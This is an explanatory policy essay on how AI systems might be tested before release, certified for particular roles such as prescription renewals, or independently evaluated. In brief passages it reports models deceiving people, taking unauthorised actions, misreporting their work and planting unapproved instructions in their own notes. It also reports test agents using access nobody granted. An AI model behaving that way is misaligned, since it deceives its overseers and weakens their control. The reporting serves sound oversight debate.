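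OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved it. According to Entrepreneur, OpenAI shelved it because tests showed that the model was deceptive, took unauthorised actions, and was more likely than earlier products to misrepresent what it had done. During training it sometimes slipped unapproved instructions into notes that summarised its work. In one of them it wrote that it was "freed" and should "feel no obligation to be subservient". OpenAI called this behaviour extremely rare.

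OpenAI had also slowed some of its most advanced projects to strengthen security, which its president, Greg Brockman, called "a very painful retooling". After the September incident, it paused training of its most capable models.

These decisions, including the shelving of a flagship model, are difficult to reconcile with the bleakest version of the argument about incentives, Hinton's claim that the leaders of these companies care only about money. They also show that a company can apply something like a binding test at short notice and survive it. In these cases pre-release review happened without a law, although PYMNTS and others had treated it as a question for Washington.

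Supporters of a law can accept all of that and still want one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a summer of alarming headlines, when a bad release would have been especially damaging, and nothing obliges it or Anthropic to hold a model back when the public is less alarmed. OpenAI also did not publish a pass mark for the model, so outsiders cannot tell how much deception would have been acceptable or whether a rival's model would have met the same standard. The public also hears mainly about the models that companies hold back. If a company found something worrying in a model and released it anyway, outsiders would probably learn of it only from a leak or an accident.

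## The case for proving a system separately for each role

A binding test before release gives one verdict on a model that people will use for very different kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra could draft letters in one office and renew prescriptions in another. A mistake that wastes a few minutes in the first office could put a patient in hospital in the second. Some physicians, lawyers and engineers therefore want to verify a system in a particular job. They use "system" to mean the model together with its instructions, its tools, the records it can see and the people who supervise it. Under their approach, a regulator or a hospital decides whether a system may do a particular job with a given level of supervision, rather than whether Astra is safe in general. The system gets more freedom as evidence accumulates.

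In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, senior fellow Alon Bergman applied this idea to the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models, which he said examine the model, but "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". The idea predates language models. The Air Registration Board required proof that the automatic landing system Lighthill admired in 1972 could land aircraft, and its approval covered only that task.

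### The stages

Most versions of the idea have five stages, and a system that renews prescriptions can illustrate all of them. The first is a *bench test*, in which the system decides on a few thousand old requests and testers compare its decisions with those of doctors. No patient depends on these decisions, so the testers can include rare and dangerous cases. But the old requests already contain the answers to whatever a doctor thought to ask the patient, so a bench test can't show whether the system would have asked the same questions.

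In a *supervised trial*, the system talks to real patients and proposes a decision, which a doctor approves or rejects before anything reaches the pharmacy. The trial shows how the system handles patients who forget a drug's name or leave out a symptom. But it saves the doctor little time, and a doctor who has seen two hundred good proposals in a row may start approving them without much thought.

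Under *limited independence*, the system sends a narrow range of renewals itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards. Some mistakes will now reach patients, so this stage suits jobs where a reviewer can still correct them. With *wider independence*, the system handles more drugs or more patients, and doctors check only a sample.

The supervisor can *withdraw permission* at any point. If complaints rise, or the company replaces the underlying model, the supervisor moves the system back a stage or switches it off. This only works if somebody keeps measuring the system after it has permission, and the supervisor should decide in advance which results would count against it.

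A single test of a general model is cheaper than the staged approach and can catch dangers that are the same in every job, but it can't examine any one job closely. The staged approach provides much stronger evidence about one use and almost none about the others.

### MYCIN and the sepsis alarm

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its several hundred rules linked evidence such as a bacterium's shape and the patient's condition to the probable cause of an infection.

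Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN in a comparison published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. They took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten treatment plans for each. One plan was MYCIN's and one was the treatment the patient had received. The others came from five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every plan without knowing who had written it. They judged MYCIN's plans acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%.

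MYCIN beat the best specialist by just two ratings, so the study shows only that it was about as good as the specialists. Even so, it never entered routine use. Hospitals kept their records on paper, so a doctor had to type answers to dozens of questions at a terminal, which could take half an hour. The program covered only a few kinds of infection, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for a bad recommendation. The 1979 study tested MYCIN's advice but gave little evidence of whether it could do a job on a ward. A supervised trial would have exposed the typing problem within days.

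Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, before outsiders had checked it. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and delays in treating it can kill. The model calculated a risk score from each patient's record and could alert staff when the score rose. Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

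In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The area under the curve was 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis it correctly flagged, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics, and they were the ones an alarm could have helped most.

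Epic objected that Wong's group had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. This implies that a hospital could not use Epic's own figures to predict how the alarm would perform there. Epic rebuilt the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. In 2024 the FDA authorised a different company's AI tool for sepsis, the first to go through the agency's review. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required suppliers of certified record software to give hospitals information about the data behind their predictive tools and about any outside validation. The health department proposed dropping much of this requirement in December 2025.

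A second Michigan study, also from 2024, helps explain why Epic's original model had looked better than it was. The area under the curve was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected an infection. An evaluation of its predictions can easily miss this reliance on doctors' suspicions, which is decisive because the model is meant to warn doctors of something they don't know.

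### Licences for clinical AI

The FDA clears most medical AI as a device with a narrow purpose, such as spotting a suspicious patch on a lung scan. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) count more than 1,000 such clearances and argue that the approach suits language models poorly, since doctors already use these models for many kinds of diagnosis and treatment. They propose licensing AI roughly as states license doctors.

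In the parallel Penn LDI sets out, a developer would first have to show that the system has specified skills, in a kind of national board examination. The system would then do a "residency", a supervised pilot at an accredited health system. The licence would list the functions the system may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow. The system would retake updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation, demand repairs, or suspend or revoke its licence.

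Liability for errors would also shift from the supervising clinician and the hospital, who would be liable for a system with a restricted licence or a risky function, to the developer as the system gained independence in less risky work. The developer would then have a reason not to ask for more independence than its evidence could support.

Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in April 2026. An AI would have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, then work under supervision in, for example, a rural clinic that had lost its doctors. Its licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps there but not prescribe, and the licence would expire after a year or two. They want Congress to create a federal office to run the scheme, funded by fees from developers.

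The comparison with doctors is weakest at the examination. An examiner can test a young doctor on a few hundred questions because people who answer those correctly usually know the related material and have ordinary common sense. Vafa and colleagues found that this inference is unsafe for language models, so an AI's assessment has to depend more on the residency than a person's does.

A licence for software also covers every copy. A doctor's blind spot affects her own patients, but a fault in a licensed model could appear in every clinic at once. However, a thousand clinics using the same model can produce evidence about it much faster than one doctor can build up a record.

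### Utah's prescription trials

Utah has come closest to trying this. In 2024 its legislature created an office that can waive state rules for a company while it tests an AI product. Under the office's first medical agreement, the start-up Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, credits the service with meaningful safeguards.

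*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) describes the procedure for renewing a prescription with AI. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the name and dose and compares them with a national database of prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, new symptoms, other medicines and allergies, and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The 192 drugs it may renew range from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner.

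Doctronic had tested its AI before the trial, but on a different job. The company's study compared the AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. Their leading diagnoses matched in 81% of cases and their treatment plans in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new complaint requires different information from deciding whether to continue a drug the patient already takes, so the trial had to test the AI almost from the beginning.

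In the trial's first phase, doctors approve every renewal for 250 patients before it goes out. In the second, they review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out. In the third, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a figure for any of these measures.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). The American College of Physicians later gave a reason to worry about the next phases. A refill request can be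 the moment when a doctor notices that an illness is getting worse, and the decision may depend on laboratory tests or on whether the patient takes the drug properly.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI withheld renewal in the other 28% of cases, and doctors called 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious.

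These figures are encouraging, but they rest on a small sample, and Doctronic's own doctors supplied them. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about dizziness, a doctor might approve the renewal without learning that the patient was dizzy. The reviewers also knew they were checking a machine's decision, unlike the judges in the MYCIN study.

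About three months into the trial, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, and the office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited. The state has since arranged an independent evaluation. After seven months, the trial was still in its first phase.

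Later agreements in Utah do set pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce describes an agreement with the company Legion for psychiatric drugs. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) covers three more that the state announced in October. One lets Nolla Health's app write first prescriptions for acne, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives its patient numbers.

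| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants | First prescriptions and renewals of eight acne treatments for the skin |
| Doctors review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
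| Continuing checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a case that the system must always hand to a doctor. Doctronic's 91% would miss both of the other companies' pass marks, while its 97% would meet Nolla's but not Legion's. Whether Doctronic passes therefore depends partly on how many doctors vote. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the licensing board, claims that reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. If that is right, two competent doctors would probably miss Legion's mark too, at least on Doctronic's mix of cases. A pass mark for agreement should therefore start from how often doctors agree with each other, and count dangerous disagreements separately, as Nolla's rule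 does.

Utah can also waive only its own rules. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, and the trial continues partly because the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What a clean record proves

Suppose Doctronic completed its first phase without a single dangerous renewal. A short calculation shows how much that would establish. If each case goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

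(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 250 patients with one renewal each, the limit is 1.2%, or one dangerous renewal in 83. For the 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it is about one in 417. To show that errors happen no more than once in 50,000 cases, doctors would have to review 150,000 renewals and find nothing wrong. If they check 5% to 10% of renewals, the system would have to issue 1.5 to 3 million before they had reviewed that many.

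Utah's early phases can therefore rule out frequent errors but not rare ones, which will show up only in later use, through the monthly samples, complaints and pharmacists who query a renewal. The rule also assumes that *p* stays the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might well help patients, but it would make the earlier reviews weaker evidence about the tuned system.

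### Driverless cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* = 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, they would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

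Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove self-driving cars safe before the public used them, and that regulation would have to adapt as evidence came in. Injuries are a more practical measure than deaths. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher.

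California approved self-driving cars in stages, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and serving the public. Waymo has since gathered the largest record. In 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the company estimated for human drivers in the same cities. By September 2025 the total was 127 million miles and the reduction was about 90%. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found two injury claims, where human drivers would have produced about 26.

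Waymo's researchers took part in all these comparisons, and the human figures include corrections for crashes that drivers never report, but the differences are too large for those corrections to explain. There was much less evidence on deaths. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would put the upper limit on the death rate at about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate that RAND used. Averages can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, a situation too rare to show up in injury totals.

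General Motors' driverless company, Cruise, held the same kinds of permit in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of its cars, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had not shown officials the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The state could withdraw permission quickly, but it depended on Cruise for evidence about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. The regulator could have learned nothing about Cruise from Waymo's good record, although both companies did the same job in the same city.

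### Levels, certificates and the EU's categories

Driving is a single job with its own permits, whereas AI agents can take on hundreds of jobs. Some researchers want a common scale for how freely an agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington, defines five levels by what the user still does. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work. The user then becomes a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who signs off only on certain steps, and, at the highest level, an observer.

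A highly capable model can work at any of these levels, so its developer chooses the level independently of its ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, therefore concludes that capability benchmarks are insufficient and testers should also measure how much user involvement an agent requires.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to one model with a specific set of prompts and tools in a specific environment. It would accompany the agent so that other agents and developers could read it. A coding assistant might be allowed to work on a test server while its user observes, but need approval for each change to a bank's payment system.

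This is a proposal, and no organization issues such certificates. It also needs some adjustment for cases like Utah's, where the user is a patient who can't tell whether a renewal is wise, and a doctor the patient may never meet supervises the AI. A certificate would have to specify whose approval counts.

The European Union's AI Act already makes permission depend on a system's role. It lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit, and separately covers AI in regulated products like medical devices. General-purpose models have their own rules. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The company must repeat the assessment after any substantial change and keep monitoring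 the system in use.

For most of the listed uses, though, the company assesses its own system. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can itself declare that the software meets the requirements, and regulators may not look at its files until later.

None of this is in force yet for these systems. The rules were due to cover the listed uses in August 2026 and the products a year later, but the technical standards that companies would follow were late. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. By December 2027, companies will probably have replaced the models inside many of today's systems several times.

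### Uses that nobody certified

The main objection to permission by role is that people don't wait for a certificate before they use a general system for something new. Doctors already consult general models this way, as Bressman and colleagues acknowledge, and so do patients. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. In Doctronic's trial, doctors review a few hundred renewals, but they don't review the conversations about symptoms that people have with its free medical chatbot, which had handled more than 14 million chats before the trial began. The agreement with Utah doesn't cover that service.

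Supporters can reply that permission should attach to tools and access. A chatbot can tell a patient to take more of a drug, but it can't make a pharmacy dispense it without a prescriber's authority, which Utah controls, and a connection to the pharmacy's system. Hospitals can decide which software may write in a patient's record, and banks can decide which may move money. EU duties also apply to whoever changes a system's purpose. A firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants takes on the obligations of a high-risk system's provider, even though the chatbot's maker never intended that use. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, from a health law centre at Harvard, describes a licence that would cover the base model but specify the work it may do.

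The reply works well where an institution, such as a pharmacy, stands between the AI and the harm, but less well where the AI's output can cause harm directly. A manager who pastes fifty applications into a chatbot and asks for the best five needs no special access, and the rejected applicants are unlikely to find out that a chatbot was used. Bad medical advice can hurt someone who never goes to a pharmacy.

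Certifying a system for one role also depends on access controls that work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had permission to take part in a test, but they used access that nobody had given them. A model that can guide a biologist towards a dangerous virus has that ability whether it is certified to renew prescriptions or to mark exams. A hospital could supervise the renewals for years without discovering it, so the model itself must be tested for it.

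## The case for independent measurement without a power to block

Supporters of independent measurement want outsiders to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before release and report what they find. The company would still decide whether to release the model and answer for the consequences. Anthropic and Hassabis want an authority that can stop a release. OpenAI does not, and the White House officially does not either.

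### Why stop short of a veto

One reason to leave out a power to block is that the science of measurement is unsettled. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause reading of OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. They lack agreed methods even for hacking and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Evaluators with a veto would have to decide which results are unacceptable, but they can report results and their uncertainty without drawing that line.

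FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI and a US government testing centre wrote the questions, and Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models. The models generally got around half right, and the best got about 67%. They answered most questions even when they recognised that someone could misuse the answer. A company could use these results to improve its filters, but nobody has shown that a model becomes too dangerous to release at 70%, or at 90%.

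A president could also use a veto to favour some companies and punish others. The suspension and unexplained return of Anthropic's Fable 5 had already raised this worry. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who calls the administration's plans a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Khan criticises much of OpenAI's proposal but accepts that preventing a single government censor from controlling releases is a legitimate aim.

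The third argument is that independent measurement could give early warning to the people who would have to defend themselves. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that AI companies learn what their models can do weeks or months before potential victims can prepare. They cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Anthropic's Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. A county election office that hears this three weeks before release can update its software and ask for help, even if no one can stop the release. The argument is weaker for biology, because a hospital can do much less with three weeks' notice of a model that helps people make a virus.

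### Five schemes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has a role in most American plans of this kind. The administration renamed it in the autumn, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", but most of the documents use the old name. It already tests models under agreements with five companies. Ball and Frazier proposed a broader voluntary scheme in May 2026. President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, and OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) a day later. Six companies signed the White House accord in September.

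| Scheme | Who gets access | When | What is published | After a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI, if the company agrees | Before release, with no fixed period reported | No reported duty; CAISI has stopped publishing its model reports | CAISI gives the company feedback |
| Ball and Frazier | CAISI, if the company agrees | Two or three weeks before general release | The evaluations behind a warning | Another agency helps likely victims prepare |
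| Executive order | Federal agencies, if the company agrees | Up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners" | Nothing required; the benchmarks may be secret | No stated consequence; trusted partners get early access |
| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI, by law | Before public release, within a legal time limit | The findings and the company's response | CAISI recommends changes; the company may still release |
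| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | During training and deployment | No reported duty | The company's own team fixes problems; a board committee reviews compliance |

### Testing by consent

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026), a CIO.com report, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. The centre tests models before release and can suggest safety improvements, but it can't compel a company to submit a model or accept its advice.

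Ball and Frazier wanted to build on these agreements because they doubted that the president could make testing compulsory. President Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require AI testing in a 2023 order, which Trump rescinded in 2025. That law lets a president give defence contracts priority, subsidise the production of critical goods and collect information from companies, for instance by inspecting their books. Ball and Frazier thought that none of these powers clearly allows a president to make a company hand over a model. They dismissed two other laws, on economic emergencies and on communications, more quickly. Five weeks later the government suspended Fable 5 using export controls, which were not on their list. They may still have been right that no existing law supports routine testing, but officials did not need such a law to stop a particular model.

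Under their scheme, if CAISI found that a model would expose important systems to attack, it would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA could then use a federal emergency fund to pay for help, such as searching networks for weaknesses and intruders, but only if its director found that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a strong hacking model would probably qualify. The release would clearly be significant, but a model's general ability to hack doesn't identify a specific incident, so the scheme might fail at this step even if CAISI's test worked.

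CAISI weakened over the year. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November, reports that the administration hired and fired a director within days in April, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. AP puts the centre's annual budget at $10 million, which is less than the $15 million that Sexton considered too small and about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

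Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute CAISI's findings, while others think the connection could bring it influence and money. Either way, the political argument against a veto also applies to measurement, because officials who can't block a model can still suppress a report, and a report is all that a scheme without a veto produces.

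The centre still publishes guidance. In October it helped write ten voluntary practices for handling agents that escape their controls during training or tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These may help the companies, but a hospital can't use them to find out what a new model can do.

### The secret framework

The executive order followed Ball and Frazier's voluntary approach but gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then give the government access and help it choose which trusted partners get the model early. The order also tells CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals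 and community banks get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It rules out using this process as a licence for releasing AI.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and that some industry officials wanted 14. The 30 days in the signed order end when the company plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which can be well before public release.

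Officials completed the detailed framework by August but did not publish it. Nolan's sources said it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. It seems to leave out models with published weights, which no one can withdraw after release. Companies are to submit nearly finished models and reportedly limit their own employees' access during the review. If they do, the voluntary scheme will restrict internal use, which a binding test before release might not do.

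The secrecy led the group Protect Democracy to sue federal agencies. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports the concern that officials could use the framework to conceal manipulation and corruption. By mid-September the government had given Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed, and no full version appears to have come out by December.

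The process may also be less voluntary than it looks. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form" but with "mandatory implications". A company has reason to consider what happened to Fable 5 before it declines a review.

### A compulsory test and a voluntary audit

OpenAI would make testing compulsory, but only for the most capable models and only once CAISI has the staff and skill to do it. CAISI would examine the model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. The law would also specify when a later version needs a new evaluation. OpenAI wants Congress to replace state laws on the same risks with this national system. Khan warns that the state laws could disappear years before anyone has the methods to run the national one.

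In September OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objects that a well-resourced lab already does everything on OpenAI's list, so the burden would fall on smaller companies. The proposal had not become law by December. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs after the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators would have to join them, as would 40 Republican representatives if the Democrats have 250 House seats.

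Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a one-page accord on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of supervision: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Most of this is an audit of the company's controls, which need not include a new test of what each model can do.

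On 3 December the companies and the White House set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committees meet. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the companies will choose and pay the people who check them.

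### What force a report has

The main criticism, as Hatheway (2026) puts it in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, is that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. If CAISI told a company that its model could help people make a dangerous virus, OpenAI's proposal would let the company publish the warning and release the model the same day. Khan therefore compares the scheme to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure rule.

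She is more worried about the deadline. Suppose five companies each submit a model in one month and CAISI can finish only two evaluations in time. The other three models could go on sale unexamined, without any penalty. Supporters can answer that without a deadline, a government could block a model by understaffing its evaluators. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would reduce the risk of unexamined models going on sale without letting officials delay indefinitely.

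The reply to the wider criticism is that a finding can have consequences even if the evaluator can't block deployment. A company that has to publish a bad result may lose customers, and its rivals and outside researchers can check its explanation. But this only works if results are published. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the executive order doesn't require the government to disclose how it assesses models. CAISI's reports are also on hold, so the American schemes now operating provide little of the disclosure they are supposed to rely on.

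Liability could make it expensive for a company to ignore an evaluator's warning. If someone used a model to attack a hospital after an evaluator had described that danger, the hospital's lawyers could show that the company knew about it. OpenAI's proposal says companies should have no blanket protection from responsibility for severe harm. As Khan notes, it doesn't say how careful a company must be, who may sue, or whether following the evaluation rules would count as a defence. As supporters of a binding test point out, lawsuits would also do little about a pandemic.

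The federal government could also use its purchasing to encourage testing. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants agencies to "prohibit procurement of products and services that rely on unevaluated frontier models" in sensitive settings. This would give companies a strong reason to take part in testing, but "unevaluated" could mean either that a model hasn't been tested or that it hasn't passed. Under the first reading, a model with terrible results would still qualify. Under the second, CAISI would need a pass mark, which supporters say isn't yet scientifically possible, and would gain a veto over sales to the government. Requiring a pass would have more effect, and companies could still sell models that failed to everyone else.

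Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in the same report, calls OpenAI's plan "evidence-producing" rather than "accountability-producing". That is fair, but the evidence would still help customers and legislators who now depend mostly on the companies' own accounts.

### Whether an outside finding has changed a release

No public case shows that an outside evaluator's finding, by itself, made a company postpone, restrict or cancel a release. Such cases may exist, since companies and governments keep many results confidential.

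Fable 5 comes closest to an exception. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the June export controls also covered Mythos 5, and that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen both models' security before they returned. An outside company's discovery did change what customers could use, but it came after release and had this effect because officials issued an order. It is therefore better evidence for a power to block than for measurement without one. Forlini also reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, but does not say what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything.

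In April, Anthropic itself chose to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and outside tests supported that decision. In August, Nolan reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions, including deceptive emails, against real people and organisations while testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute responded by building stronger controls for its own tests. Nolan mentions no change to either model's release.

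Outside findings have led developers to fix problems. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so often. Anthropic published this advice in May 2025, released a later version the same month, and said it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions, so it is unclear how much difference Apollo's advice made.

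## The case against making release wait for a test

Most people who oppose requiring a test before release object to the delay, not to testing itself. They argue that developers and users learn what a model can do mainly by using it, and that a rule keeping a model from the public until it passes a test does more harm than it prevents. They give several reasons, not all of which are consistent with each other.

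### Where the harm happens

One argument against making release wait for a test comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who expect AI's effects to arrive gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that whether an ability is harmful depends on context that a model often doesn't have. In their example of phishing, a criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving away a password may ask a model to read public posts by a company's staff, pick out a target and write a friendly email. A salesperson might ask for the same things. Only the criminal's own code, which links the steps, reveals their purpose. A tester will find that the model writes persuasive emails, and a developer who removes that ability takes it away from everyone, including salespeople.

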